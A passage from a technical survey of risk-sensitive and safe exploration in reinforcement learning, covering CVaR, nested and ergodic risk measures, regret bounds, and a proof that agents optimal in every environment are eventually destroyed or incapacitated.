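Under lifetime CVaR, the worst quarter of runs in the last column consists of the 4 per cent that end in ruin and 21 per cent that get 3 points per step. The score is therefore 0.21 × 3 / 0.25 = 2.52, and the agent gambles. At this τ, it accepts any chance of ruin below one in six. To make it refuse a 4 per cent chance, the designer would have to set τ below 0.06.

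The long-run exponential criterion applies the exponential formula to the total reward after T steps and then divides by T. If p is the chance of ruin, the gamble scores

$$-\frac{1}{\beta T}\ln\left(p+(1-p)\,e^{-3\beta T}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

The expression inside the logarithm is always at least p, so the gamble's score before dividing by T is at most ln(1/p)/β, however long the agent runs. The certain option gains one point per step. With β = 0.1 and a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, the gamble's score is at most about 138 points, so an agent that plans more than about 138 steps ahead refuses the gamble. Over an endless run, the agent refuses any gamble with a positive chance of permanent zero reward.

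Like the logarithm of wealth, this strict criterion cannot rank options that all carry some chance of permanent zero reward. Lifetime CVaR can rank one-time risks of different sizes, but only because it permits some of them.

### Judging the same risk at different times

A static risk measure scores the outcome once, at a fixed time. The outcome is usually the total reward at the end of an episode. The result is easy to interpret, but *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) notes that the best policy under a static measure may depend on the agent's whole history, not only its present state.

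A static measure can also lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Suppose a rover maximises CVaR with τ = 0.5 and there is an even chance of a dust storm. Without a storm it earns 20 points. In a storm it can shelter and earn 4, or drive on and earn either 2 or 8 with equal probability. Before the weather is known, the worst half of its outcomes are those with a storm. Driving on through a storm earns 5 on average, compared with 4 for sheltering, so the rover plans to drive on. Once the storm begins, the worst half of the outcomes of driving on earns only 2, so the rover shelters instead, even though its plan had already accounted for a storm.

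Time consistency rules out this kind of reversal. Let ρ_t be the score that the agent would give at time t, using what it knows by then. The scores are time-consistent if, for any two prospects X and X′,

$$\rho_{t+1}(X)\le\rho_{t+1}(X')\ \text{in every possible case}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\rho_t(X)\le\rho_t(X')$$

In the example, once the weather is known, the decision to drive on scores no better than sheltering, whichever kind of weather it is. Yet it scores better before the weather is known, so CVaR of the total is not time-consistent.

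A nested risk measure restores consistency by working backwards. It applies a one-step measure σ to the last step, then applies the one-step measure again to the resulting scores, and so on:

$$\rho_t(X)=\sigma_t\big(\sigma_{t+1}(\cdots\sigma_{N-1}(X)\cdots)\big)$$

In a storm, driving on now scores 2 and sheltering scores 4. The rover applies CVaR again to these scores and the 20 points for calm weather, so it plans from the start to shelter. The recursion suits reinforcement learning because each state's score depends only on the scores of the states that can follow it. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* adopts nested measures for this reason.

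But the result is harder to interpret. The score of 2 for driving on is the mean of the worst quarter of all outcomes, even though τ is one half. Over ten steps with τ = 0.25, nested CVaR can concentrate on about one run in a million, which makes the agent far more cautious than a reader would expect from τ alone. The exponential criterion avoids this problem when the total is undiscounted, because applying it step by step gives the same answer as applying it once to the total.

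### Risk for an agent that never finishes

Rojas and Lee argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025, revised 2026) that neither static nor nested risk measures suit continual learning. They assume that any continual learner has finite memory and some plasticity, and derive one axiom from each assumption.

They take their definition of plasticity from *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025), which measures it in bits. The definition starts from mutual information, I(X;Y), the amount that one variable reveals about another. Suppose a rover's sensor reports wind or calm each morning with equal probability. If the rover always parks in wind and drives in calm, the report determines its action, and the two share one bit. If it follows the report nine times out of ten, they share about 0.53 bits. If it drives regardless of the report, they share none.

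For observations O from step a to step b and actions A from step c to step d, plasticity is

$$\mathbb{I}(O_{a:b}\to A_{c:d})=\sum_{i=\max(a,c)}^{d} I\big(O_{a:\min(b,i)};\,A_i\;\big|\;O_{1:a-1},\,A_{1:i-1}\big)$$

Each term measures how much information the observations up to step i provide about action i, beyond what earlier actions and the observations before step a already provide. Because the measure conditions on the past, a long-standing habit doesn't count as a response to recent observations.

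Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals the empowerment of its environment, where empowerment is the capacity of either one to influence what the other does next. For example, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank because it can bring about more outcomes. They also show that plasticity and empowerment over the same interaction add up to a fixed quantity of shared information, so an agent may have to give up some of one to gain more of the other. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) applies the same measure to a single agent in a particular environment.

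This notion of plasticity is broad enough that the rover that parks in wind, which never learns anything, still scores one bit of plasticity every morning for as long as it runs.

Rojas and Lee extend the measure to risk by pairing each observation with the agent's current risk attitude, such as its value of τ, and call the result risk-aware plasticity. Their feasibility axiom requires that the agent can compute its risk assessment from a finite stretch of observations. Their plasticity axiom requires that risk-aware plasticity be positive infinitely often, with probability one. This means that new observations and changes in risk attitude should keep influencing how the agent assesses risk and behaves.

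They argue that static measures have a problem whether the fixed time N is infinite or finite. An infinite N would require the agent to have infinite memory, while a finite N means that nothing that happens afterwards can affect the assessment. Their objection to nested measures is that a nested score is valid only if time consistency holds at every later step. They take this to mean that later observations cannot change how risky one prospect looks relative to another. The agent must then either ignore new observations or invalidate its earlier calculation.

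Their alternative is the ergodic risk measure, a sequence of risk assessments with two properties. At each step the agent can compute the assessment accurately from a finite stretch of recent history, and nothing strictly enforces time consistency. They model continual learning as an endless sequence of decision problems, and within each problem the agent maximises the long-run average of a risk measure of its reward at each step:

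$$\bar\rho^{\,\pi}=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac1h\sum_{n=1}^{h}\rho_\tau[R_n]$$

If ρ is CVaR with τ = 0.25 and each step lasts an hour, this is the rover's long-run mean reward over its worst 25% of hours, which an engineer could check against a log.

Rojas and Lee also prove that the objective keeps a weaker form of consistency. Under a fixed policy in a fixed environment, the estimate eventually settles, and from then on the ranking of prospects can reverse only by a margin that shrinks to zero. They consider this stability useful because an agent that changed its preferences at every step would be hard to rely on.

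### Does time consistency prevent learning?

A time-consistent agent can still change its mind when it learns something. The condition applies only if one prospect scores at least as well as another in every case that could arise at the next step. If the rover judges the northern slope less risky than the southern one today, it can consistently reverse that judgement tomorrow after seeing a rockfall on the northern slope, because in most of the cases that could have arisen it would have seen no rockfall.

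Ordinary expectation is a counterexample to the argument. It is both nested and time-consistent, because the average of tomorrow's expected values is today's expected value, yet an agent that maximises expected reward can learn. Rojas and Lee treat expectation as a special case of a risk measure and state that their results apply to it, so their argument would also rule out the expected return.

Their formal axiom doesn't exclude nested measures either. An agent with a fixed policy that reacts to its sensors, like the rover that parks in wind, has positive plasticity at every step. The verbal version of the axiom is stricter because it requires observations to change the risk assessment itself, but a learner with a nested measure can meet it by updating its estimates.

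The case against static measures is also weaker than it looks. An agent can measure risk over the next N steps and measure it again at every step, so later observations do count. It doesn't need a large memory to use a long history, because it can often replace the history with a running total or estimate. Rojas and Lee argue similarly that discounting makes an agent lose plasticity, since even with γ = 0.999 a reward 6,000 steps away counts for only about 0.25% of its value. But if the agent discounts from its present step, that reward is discounted less as the agent gets closer to it.

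The definition of an ergodic risk measure uses a finite stretch of history, which can be any length and can vary from step to step. The agent's whole past is finite at every step, so an agent that remembered everything would satisfy the definition. The definition seems to need a fixed limit on the length to express the finite memory that motivates it.

Wang and Delage show that nested measures can work in an endless task. They replace the expectation in the usual average-cost problem with a one-step risk measure, 𝓡, nested over T steps, and divide by T as T grows. The best policy then follows from

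$$g+h(x)=\min_a\big\{c(x,a)+\mathcal{R}(h\mid x,a)\big\}$$

Here c is the cost of an action, g is the long-run risk-adjusted cost per step, and h(x) is the relative disadvantage of being in state x. They prove that a planning algorithm and a form of Q-learning both converge to the best policy for a wide class of risk measures that includes CVaR and the exponential criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) develops a nested Q-learning method with approximate values and analyses its regret, which is how far it falls short of a reference policy while it learns.

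Wang and Delage prove that their first Q-learning algorithm converges, but it is awkward for an agent with one life because it repeatedly samples the outcome of the same action in the same state. It combines estimates from different numbers of samples so that their biases cancel. A simulator can supply these samples, but a rover can't drive down the same slope eight times from exactly the same position. Their second algorithm needs no resampling, but it covers a narrower class of risk measures, which includes the exponential criterion, and they have only experimental evidence that it converges.

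Neither approach has a theoretical guarantee for changing environments. The convergence proofs for Wang and Delage's Q-learning and for the CVaR algorithm that Rojas and Lee use both require step sizes that shrink towards zero, but an agent that has to keep adapting needs steps large enough to keep correcting its estimates.

The two objectives differ more in which risks they penalise. Suppose two rovers each lose 10 points on 1 per cent of their steps and nothing on the others. One has isolated bad steps, while the other has breakdowns that last 100 steps on average. Their long-run per-step CVaR is identical because it does not depend on the order of rewards. Under the long-run exponential criterion with β = 0.1, however, the first scores about −0.17 per step and the second about −9.9. The exponential criterion penalises long breakdowns so heavily that the second rover scores almost the same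 as one that is always broken down, which would score −10.

The same sensitivity explains why Wang and Delage need stronger assumptions than usual. Suppose a rover starts in a ditch, where it loses a point per step and has a 10 per cent chance of getting out at each step. Once out, it loses nothing. In an ordinary average-reward problem, the ditch doesn't affect the long-run score, because the rover eventually gets out. With β = 1, the exponential criterion gives a long-run score of about −0.89 per step, because the runs in which the rover stays stuck dominate the calculation even as they become rarer. Wang and Delage therefore require, roughly, that all actions in all states share some chance of leading to the same next states.

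### Learning the threshold while acting

To maximise per-step CVaR, an agent needs to know where its worst rewards begin. An equivalent formula shows why:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R)=\sup_y\;\mathbb{E}\left[y-\frac1\tau\max(y-R,0)\right]$$

The best y is the VaR. If the agent knew the VaR, maximising CVaR would be an ordinary average-reward problem with a modified reward. Because the VaR depends on the policy, the usual methods try many guesses for it and solve a separate decision problem for each. In *Burning RED* (RED stands for "reward-extended differential"), Rojas and Lee (2024) instead learn the VaR and the policy together.

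Their RED CVaR Q-learning keeps a table of action values Q, an estimate V of the VaR and an estimate C of the CVaR. After taking action A in state S, receiving reward R and arriving in state S′, it does the following:

1. It computes the extended reward R̃ = V − max(V − R, 0)/τ.
2. It computes the error δ = R̃ − C + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A), which measures how much better the step went than the estimates predicted.
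3. It moves Q(S, A) and C by small multiples of δ.
4. It moves V by a small multiple of δ + C − V if R was at or above V, and of −τδ/(1 − τ) + C − V if R was below V.

With τ = 0.25 and V = −1, a reward of −0.2 becomes −1 and a reward of −1.1 becomes −1.4. The agent gains nothing from exceeding the threshold V, and any shortfall below it is multiplied by four.

In a world with one state and one action, we can see why the last update finds the right threshold. The update is zero when R is at or above V, and a multiple of C − R when R is below V. V therefore stops drifting only when C equals the mean of the rewards below V. Combined with the update for C, this happens exactly when a fraction τ of rewards lies below V.

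Rojas and Lee prove that the tabular algorithm converges if, among other conditions, the environment is communicating and the agent keeps updating every state–action pair forever. The estimates are correct up to an additive constant, which they consider harmless because the ranking of policies usually matters more than the policies' exact values. But a constant error in the threshold could change the ranking. For instance, if V lay above every possible reward, the extended reward would be a rescaled version of R, and the agent would be risk-neutral.

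Rojas and Lee tested the algorithm on a task they designed, in which the agent takes a red or a blue pill at every step and moves to a red or a blue world. Over 50 runs of the original version, an ordinary average-reward learner came to prefer the blue world, which has the higher mean reward, while the CVaR learner came to prefer the red world, where the bad rewards are milder. In a second task, balancing an inverted pendulum, the same policy is best for both average reward and CVaR, and both learners found it in 10 runs.

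*Ergodic Risk Measures* turns the pill task into two continual problems. Rewards in the red world follow a normal distribution. Rewards in the blue world come with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, one usually worse than the other. All three distributions have a standard deviation of 0.05. The initial means are −0.7 for red and −1.0 and −0.2 for the two blue distributions.

In the first problem, these distributions stay the same, but the agent's τ switches from 0.9 to 0.1 at step 50,000. In the second, τ stays at 0.25 and the rewards change. At step 40,000, the red mean becomes −1.5 and the two blue means become −1.25 and −1.0. At step 80,000, the red mean becomes −0.5 and the blue means become −0.9 and −0.5.

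The CVaR values follow from the normal distribution. The worst quarter of red rewards averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, or about −0.76 in the initial setting. The worst quarter of blue rewards is the lower half of the worse distribution, which averages 0.80 standard deviations below that distribution's mean of −1.0, or about −1.04. The same method gives the other rows.

| Problem and phase | τ | Mean: red, blue | CVaR: red, blue | Higher CVaR |
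|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing τ, before step 50,000 | 0.9 | −0.70, −0.60 | −0.71, −0.65 | Blue |
| Changing τ, from step 50,000 | 0.1 | −0.70, −0.60 | −0.79, −1.07 | Red |
| Changing rewards, before step 40,000 | 0.25 | −0.70, −0.60 | −0.76, −1.04 | Red |
| Changing rewards, steps 40,000 to 79,999 | 0.25 | −1.50, −1.13 | −1.56, −1.29 | Blue |
| Changing rewards, from step 80,000 | 0.25 | −0.50, −0.70 | −0.56, −0.94 | Red |

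Rojas and Lee ran the first problem 50 times and the second 10 times. The agent used a constant learning rate and took a random action on one step in ten. In the first problem, it learned to stay in the blue world, then came to prefer the red world after τ changed. In the second, it found the world with the higher CVaR after each change.

The results show that the algorithm can adapt, but they are weak evidence that continual learning needs ergodic risk measures. Neither problem includes a comparison with an agent that uses a static or nested measure. In the last two phases of the second problem, the world with the higher CVaR also has the higher mean, so an ordinary average-reward learner would also have had reason to switch. In the first problem, the designers give the agent its new τ, so it doesn't have to discover a change in the world. The agent can also leave either world at the next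 step, so even its worst mistake is brief.

### Bad rewards and lost lives

The assumption that the environment is communicating rules out traps, the most serious danger for a rover, which could end up wrecked at the foot of a cliff. The condition that Wang and Delage use also rules out any trap that a careful agent could avoid. A wrecked rover stays wrecked, and a careful action has no chance of wrecking a working one, so a wrecked rover and a working rover that acts carefully have no possible next state in common.

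Rojas and Lee require only that each decision problem in their endless sequence be communicating on its own. One could therefore describe destruction as a switch to a new problem with a single state and no reward. But in their formulation the problem changes with time, independently of the agent's actions, so an agent could not learn that driving near the cliff had caused the switch.

They also prove that a problem can be continual whether or not its environment is ergodic. In their first example, one state has two actions, and the better action alternates between them. In their second, the agent starts in one of two states it can never leave, and the best action in each keeps changing. The theorem refutes the objection that ergodicity and endless learning are incompatible, but it doesn't help an agent avoid a state it can never leave.

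Even in an environment without traps, per-step CVaR gives only limited extra weight to a rare disaster. Suppose each step brings a reward r, except that with probability q, smaller than τ, it brings a loss of D. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=r-q\,(r+D),\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R)=r-\frac{q}{\tau}\,(r+D)$$

CVaR multiplies the weight of a disaster by at most 1/τ, whatever the distribution of rewards, so at τ = 0.1 the limit is ten. Suppose a safe route earns 1 point per step, while a faster one earns 1.05 but has a one-in-a-million chance per step of losing 1,000 points. Even with the disaster weighted ten times as heavily, the faster route has a CVaR of about 1.04, above the safe route's 1, so the agent takes it. The designer could get exactly the same caution here by maximising average reward after multiplying the loss, measured from the usual reward, by ten.

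A smaller τ gives the disaster more weight but leaves fewer steps to learn from. At τ = 0.001, only about one step in a thousand falls below the threshold. If the rover receives the usual reward on the step when it tips over, r + D is zero, so the factor 1/τ has no effect. Per-step CVaR doesn't count the rewards lost afterwards unless the designer adds a penalty for the fall itself.

Nested CVaR over a finite horizon includes the future rewards that an agent would lose if it were destroyed, because it applies to the value of the next state, which covers all the rewards the agent could still earn there. If destruction is worth zero and survival is worth v, a 1 per cent hazard at τ = 0.1 gives a score of 0.9v, as if the hazard were 10 per cent, and this increase applies at every step. For a rover with a planned lifetime, the nested measure is therefore a better guide to survival than a per-step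 measure, provided that the rover knows the hazard.

### Making risk-sensitive learning practical

The exponential criterion is hard to use with neural networks because its values can become extremely large or small. With β = 1, for example, a run that loses 1,000 points contributes e¹⁰⁰⁰, far beyond the range of ordinary computer arithmetic. Granados and Pacheco (2026) say that the resulting unstable and highly variable updates restricted earlier methods to simple tasks. Their paper, *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, presents an actor-critic method, which trains one component to choose actions and another to evaluate them. The method optimises the exponential criterion without representing the exponential values directly. They report that its updates are more stable and that it reliably learns risk-sensitive policies in risky versions of tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely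 used to test robot controllers.

Risk measures also do not determine how the agent should explore, since a poor score may reflect either chance or ignorance. Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov (2026) distinguish the two in *Weight a moment*. Their agent estimates the distribution of returns from each action, and represents its ignorance as a probability distribution over what those return distributions might be. It summarises each return distribution by features that capture its spread and shape as well as its mean.

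The agent explores according to the value of perfect information, the expected benefit of learning exactly how good an action is. An uncertain action is worth trying only if what the agent learns could change its choice. Earlier methods measured this benefit by expected return, whereas Zaghw and colleagues use a risk-sensitive objective. In simulations, their method estimated return distributions more accurately than Bayesian Q-learning, an earlier method that also tracks its own uncertainty. It also performed better than a matched learner that did not track its own uncertainty.

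## A proof that guaranteed optimality in every environment leads to destruction or incapacity

Zaghw and colleagues' agent tries an uncertain action only if the result could change its choice, so it may give up on an action that is actually the best. The classic convergence theorems avoid this by requiring the agent to explore forever. Q-learning is certain to find the best policy in a finite Markov decision process only if the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. *State-Separated SARSA* (2024) traces this requirement to proofs by Watkins and Dayan in 1992 and by Singh and colleagues in 2000. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a common version, in which the agent must take each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, while its policy tends towards always choosing the action with the highest estimated value.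 Epsilon-greedy exploration can meet both conditions in small problems if ε shrinks to zero slowly enough.

### Trying a lethal action for ever

Suppose one action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time. The agent's chance of surviving n tries is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.004 per cent after 1,000 tries. The agent can space its tries out, with these results:

| Chance of trying the action at step t | Number of tries, if none were fatal | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving for ever |
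|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/t | Infinite | 93% | 0 |
| 1/t² | Finite | 98% | 98% |

If the agent decides independently at each step, the number of tries is infinite exactly when the chances in the first column add up to infinity. The hazard at each step is one hundredth of that chance, so the two sums are either both finite or both infinite. As with the delivery robot, lasting survival requires the hazards to have a finite sum, so no schedule gives the agent both endless tries and a chance of surviving for ever.

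However, the agent's destruction, though certain, can be very far in the future. On the 1/t schedule, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving about 10³⁰ steps, far more than any machine will take.

All these schedules ignore what the agent has learned. That leaves open whether an agent that chose its experiments more intelligently could learn everything it needed and still survive.

### A guarantee that covers every computable environment

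Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that intelligent exploration does not remove the conflict if the agent has to do well in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. The next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, so this class includes environments with traps, hidden states and changing rules. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment never resets.

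They define the value of a policy π in an environment ν, after the history h of everything before step t, as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

Here γ_k is the discount on a reward at step k. Dividing by Γ keeps the value on the same scale as the rewards, so a steady reward of 0.5 always has a value of 0.5. If V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history, an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

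$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]=0\quad\text{with probability one, in every environment }\nu\text{ of the class}$$

Lattimore and Hutter introduced this standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), together with a weak version that requires only the gap's average over time to tend to zero. In an environment with two slot machines, for example, an agent that plays the better one but tries the other on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on meets only the weak standard.

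Even the strong version compares the agent only with what it can still achieve. A rover at the bottom of a crater, where every policy earns nothing, therefore counts as optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) shows that an agent can meet the strong version in every environment in the class if its discounting keeps its planning horizon bounded.

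### Destruction, incapacity and "No Heaven"

Cohen and colleagues do not use a single definition of destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Their theorem covers any event that can be described as a set of possible histories, including the rover crushing another lander.

An event is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring and, each time, following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

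The definition also covers harmless cases, although the word suggests damage. If engineers permanently fenced off every cliff and removed every other danger, the rover's destruction would become inaccessible even though the rover still worked. The definition also requires a fixed minimum probability, so if the rover grew so sturdy that its nth fall had only a 1/n² chance of destroying it, its destruction would count as inaccessible while remaining possible.

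The theorem's only assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value does not approach 1. The agent may still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't get nearly the maximum almost all the time. Under this assumption, with probability one, every event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. When the event is the agent's destruction, this means the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

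### The proof

Most of the proof shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose the rover keeps coming to the rim of a crater, and one possible plan is to drive over the edge.

1. Suppose the rover drives over the edge only three times in its endless life and survives each time.
2. Construct a second environment that is identical to the true one until the fourth drive over the edge. From then on, every reward is 1 for ever.
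3. A computer can simulate the second environment, since it only has to simulate the true one and count the drives. The rover's guarantee therefore covers it.
4. The rover never makes a fourth drive, so its experience is the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
5. In the second environment, the best value at the rim is 1, because one more drive would bring the maximum reward for ever. By the No Heaven assumption, the rover's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap reappears at every visit to the rim and never closes.
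6. The rover is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts its guarantee.

The same argument rules out any other finite number of drives, so the rover must drive over the edge infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend the result to plans of any fixed length by induction. If the agent carries out all but the last step of a plan infinitely often, then by the same argument it must also take the last step infinitely often.

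The proof then follows the calculation for the lethal action. If destruction stays accessible, some plan of k steps causes it with probability at least ε, and the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

The rover can't avoid falling by staying away from the rim. If the crater is always within an hour's drive, driving to it and over the edge is a plan of fixed length, so the rover must try that infinitely often too. Lowering the reward for a fall doesn't help either, because the second environment replaces everything after the fourth drive with maximum reward.

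One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but he could not find out without jumping, and it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity. The second environment in the proof formalizes this worry.

Under the theorem for weakly optimal agents, destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means on a positive fraction of all steps. If the rover could reach a cliff only on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, this theorem would not imply that it drives off.

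Cohen and colleagues discuss three asymptotically optimal agents, all of which satisfy the "try everything" result even without the No Heaven assumption. The Thompson sampling agent repeatedly draws a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that environment for a while. If it has not ruled out a paradise beyond the cliff, it will sooner or later draw that environment and try to reach it. Another agent, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more. Its probability of exploring tends to zero, but the theorem implies that this probability falls too slowly to keep the number of dangerous tries finite.

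They also ran a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. Over 20 runs, all three agents explored until they fell into traps, while a fourth agent that let a mentor explore for it avoided them. The agents were approximations that planned only six steps ahead, so the experiment illustrates the danger but does not test the theorem, which is about infinite time.

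### How standard theory avoids the problem

Most theoretical work evaluates a learner by its regret. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines regret as Tρ* minus the reward the agent collects in T steps, where ρ* is the best possible average reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step tends to zero. Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret compares the agent with the best it could have done from the beginning, so a fatal mistake permanently counts against it.

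Traps make low regret impossible to guarantee. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of one point per step forever and the other to no reward. If the agent doesn't know which is which, any policy has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly in one of the two possible environments, and its expected regret there grows in proportion to T. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes this point with a pair of environments and concludes that the agent must be able to recover from its mistakes. Choosing either door is still compatible with asymptotic optimality, because the agent afterwards does as well as it still can.

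Researchers usually avoid the problem by either dividing learning into episodes or assuming that the environment has no traps, as Kosoy notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). As a result, most methods with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

With resets, an agent can die within an episode, but no harm lasts beyond that episode. Some proofs assume both resets and an environment without traps. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019), for example, relies on repeated episodes in a communicating environment to ensure that the agent keeps visiting every state.

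Jaksch and colleagues do without resets but require the environment to have a finite diameter:

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps needed to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\big]$$

The diameter D is the average time that the hardest journey between two states takes under the best policy for that journey. If a rover in a ditch has a 1 per cent chance of getting out at each step, D is at least 100. If it can fall off a cliff and never return, D is infinite. A finite environment has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating, so a finite diameter rules out a permanently broken wheel or a fuel supply that nobody can replace, as well as destruction.

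Their algorithm, UCRL2, follows a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from the agent's experience so far.
2. It considers every environment that is statistically plausible given those estimates.
3. It finds the most rewarding of these environments and a nearly optimal policy for it.
4. It follows that policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, then starts again.

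With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after T steps in an environment with S states and A actions is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)}$$

Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in a shorter version of *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why D appears. With rewards between 0 and 1, the values of any two states differ by at most D, because the agent could move from the worse state to the better one in at most D steps on average, losing at most one point per step. A finite diameter therefore limits how much reward any mistake can lose. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm there are environments in which expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), so some dependence on D is unavoidable.

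Even without traps, the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. For 100 states, four actions, a diameter of 100 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound ensures an average loss below 0.1 points per step only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps. At one step per minute, that would take nearly seven billion years. Because the bound covers the worst case, the algorithm may learn much faster in practice.

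Optimism is dangerous if the diameter is not finite. When the agent has never tried an action, that action could plausibly lead to any state. UCRL2 therefore plans as if an untried action, such as driving off an edge, led straight to the best state it could reach. This imagined outcome resembles the paradise in the proof, except that the algorithm itself looks for the most favourable possibility.

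Jaksch and colleagues also cover changing environments, which matter most for continual learning. They allow ℓ different versions of the environment over T steps, each with a diameter of at most D. If the algorithm restarts on a suitable schedule, its regret is at most

$$65\,\ell^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,D\,S\sqrt{A\ln(T/\delta)}$$

If the environment changes at a steady rate, ℓ is proportional to T and the bound grows faster than T, so it no longer guarantees that the average loss will approach zero. Each restart also discards everything the agent has learned about danger, which is tolerable only because no danger in these environments is permanent.

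Later research has relaxed the assumption only slightly. *REGAL* (2012) extends regret bounds to weakly communicating environments, which add states that the agent cannot keep returning to under any policy. For example, a rover might start on a ledge that it can never climb back to, but it still can't fall into a trap that cuts it off from a better region. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) finds that UCRL and similar optimistic algorithms can incur regret proportional to T in such environments, and proposes an algorithm whose regret depends only on the diameter of the communicating part.

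It also proves that without prior knowledge an efficient algorithm cannot always achieve regret that grows only logarithmically with T. In its example, the agent doesn't know whether a region that would double its average reward is unreachable or just very hard to reach. An agent that gives up too soon may lose half its reward forever, so it must keep trying. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and its simple upper bound on the constant multiplying the logarithm is proportional to D³.

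### Surviving without the guarantee

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues applies only to agents with guaranteed optimality in every environment, which practical systems generally lack. Even epsilon-greedy loses its convergence guarantee in large problems because the agent cannot try every action often enough. An ordinary deep-learning agent may still drive off a cliff, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

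The proof depends on the size of the class of environments. No matter how many times the rover has driven over the edge, the class includes an environment in which the next drive leads to paradise. If the designers could rule out every possibility except that paradise begins by the tenth drive or never, ten drives would be enough to find out which was true. With a 1 per cent risk each time, the rover would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving them. If the designers knew that no paradise lay over the edge, the rover would not need to drive over it at all.

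Cohen and colleagues defend the wide class of environments because the real world is not a finite Markov decision process whose state the agent can fully observe. If the difficulty arose only in that setting, they argue, one might expect it to disappear as AI advances. But a designer can accept that the world is complicated without requiring an agent to take every conceivable paradise seriously. Giving up the guarantee for wildly improbable environments seems worthwhile if it lets a rover survive.

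A Bayesian agent automatically gives up guaranteed optimality in every environment, because it weighs each possible environment by its probability. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a discount factor of 0.9 and chooses between two actions. Action 0 always earns 0.5. Action 1 either earns 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or always earns 0. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to action 1 always earning 0, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, so the probability that action 1 earns 1 from step 0 is 1/4.

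At step 0, trying action 1 once and returning to action 0 if it fails has a value of

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875$$

This is more than the 0.5 from action 0 alone, so the agent has reason to explore. Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability of "never" rises to 102/103, and another try is now worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times1\approx0.455$$

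The agent therefore stops exploring, although it still assigns a probability of about 1 per cent to action 1 eventually producing reward. If action 1 does produce reward from step 200 onwards, the agent will never find out and will receive half the possible reward forever.

Nothing in this example is dangerous, and the agent stops only because it loses half a point on each failed try. If a failed try also destroyed the agent, trying action 1 at step 0 would be worth only 0.25. The probability that action 1 has become rewarding stays below one half at every later step, so the agent would never try it. The agent would survive, but it would be permanently suboptimal if action 1 did become rewarding.

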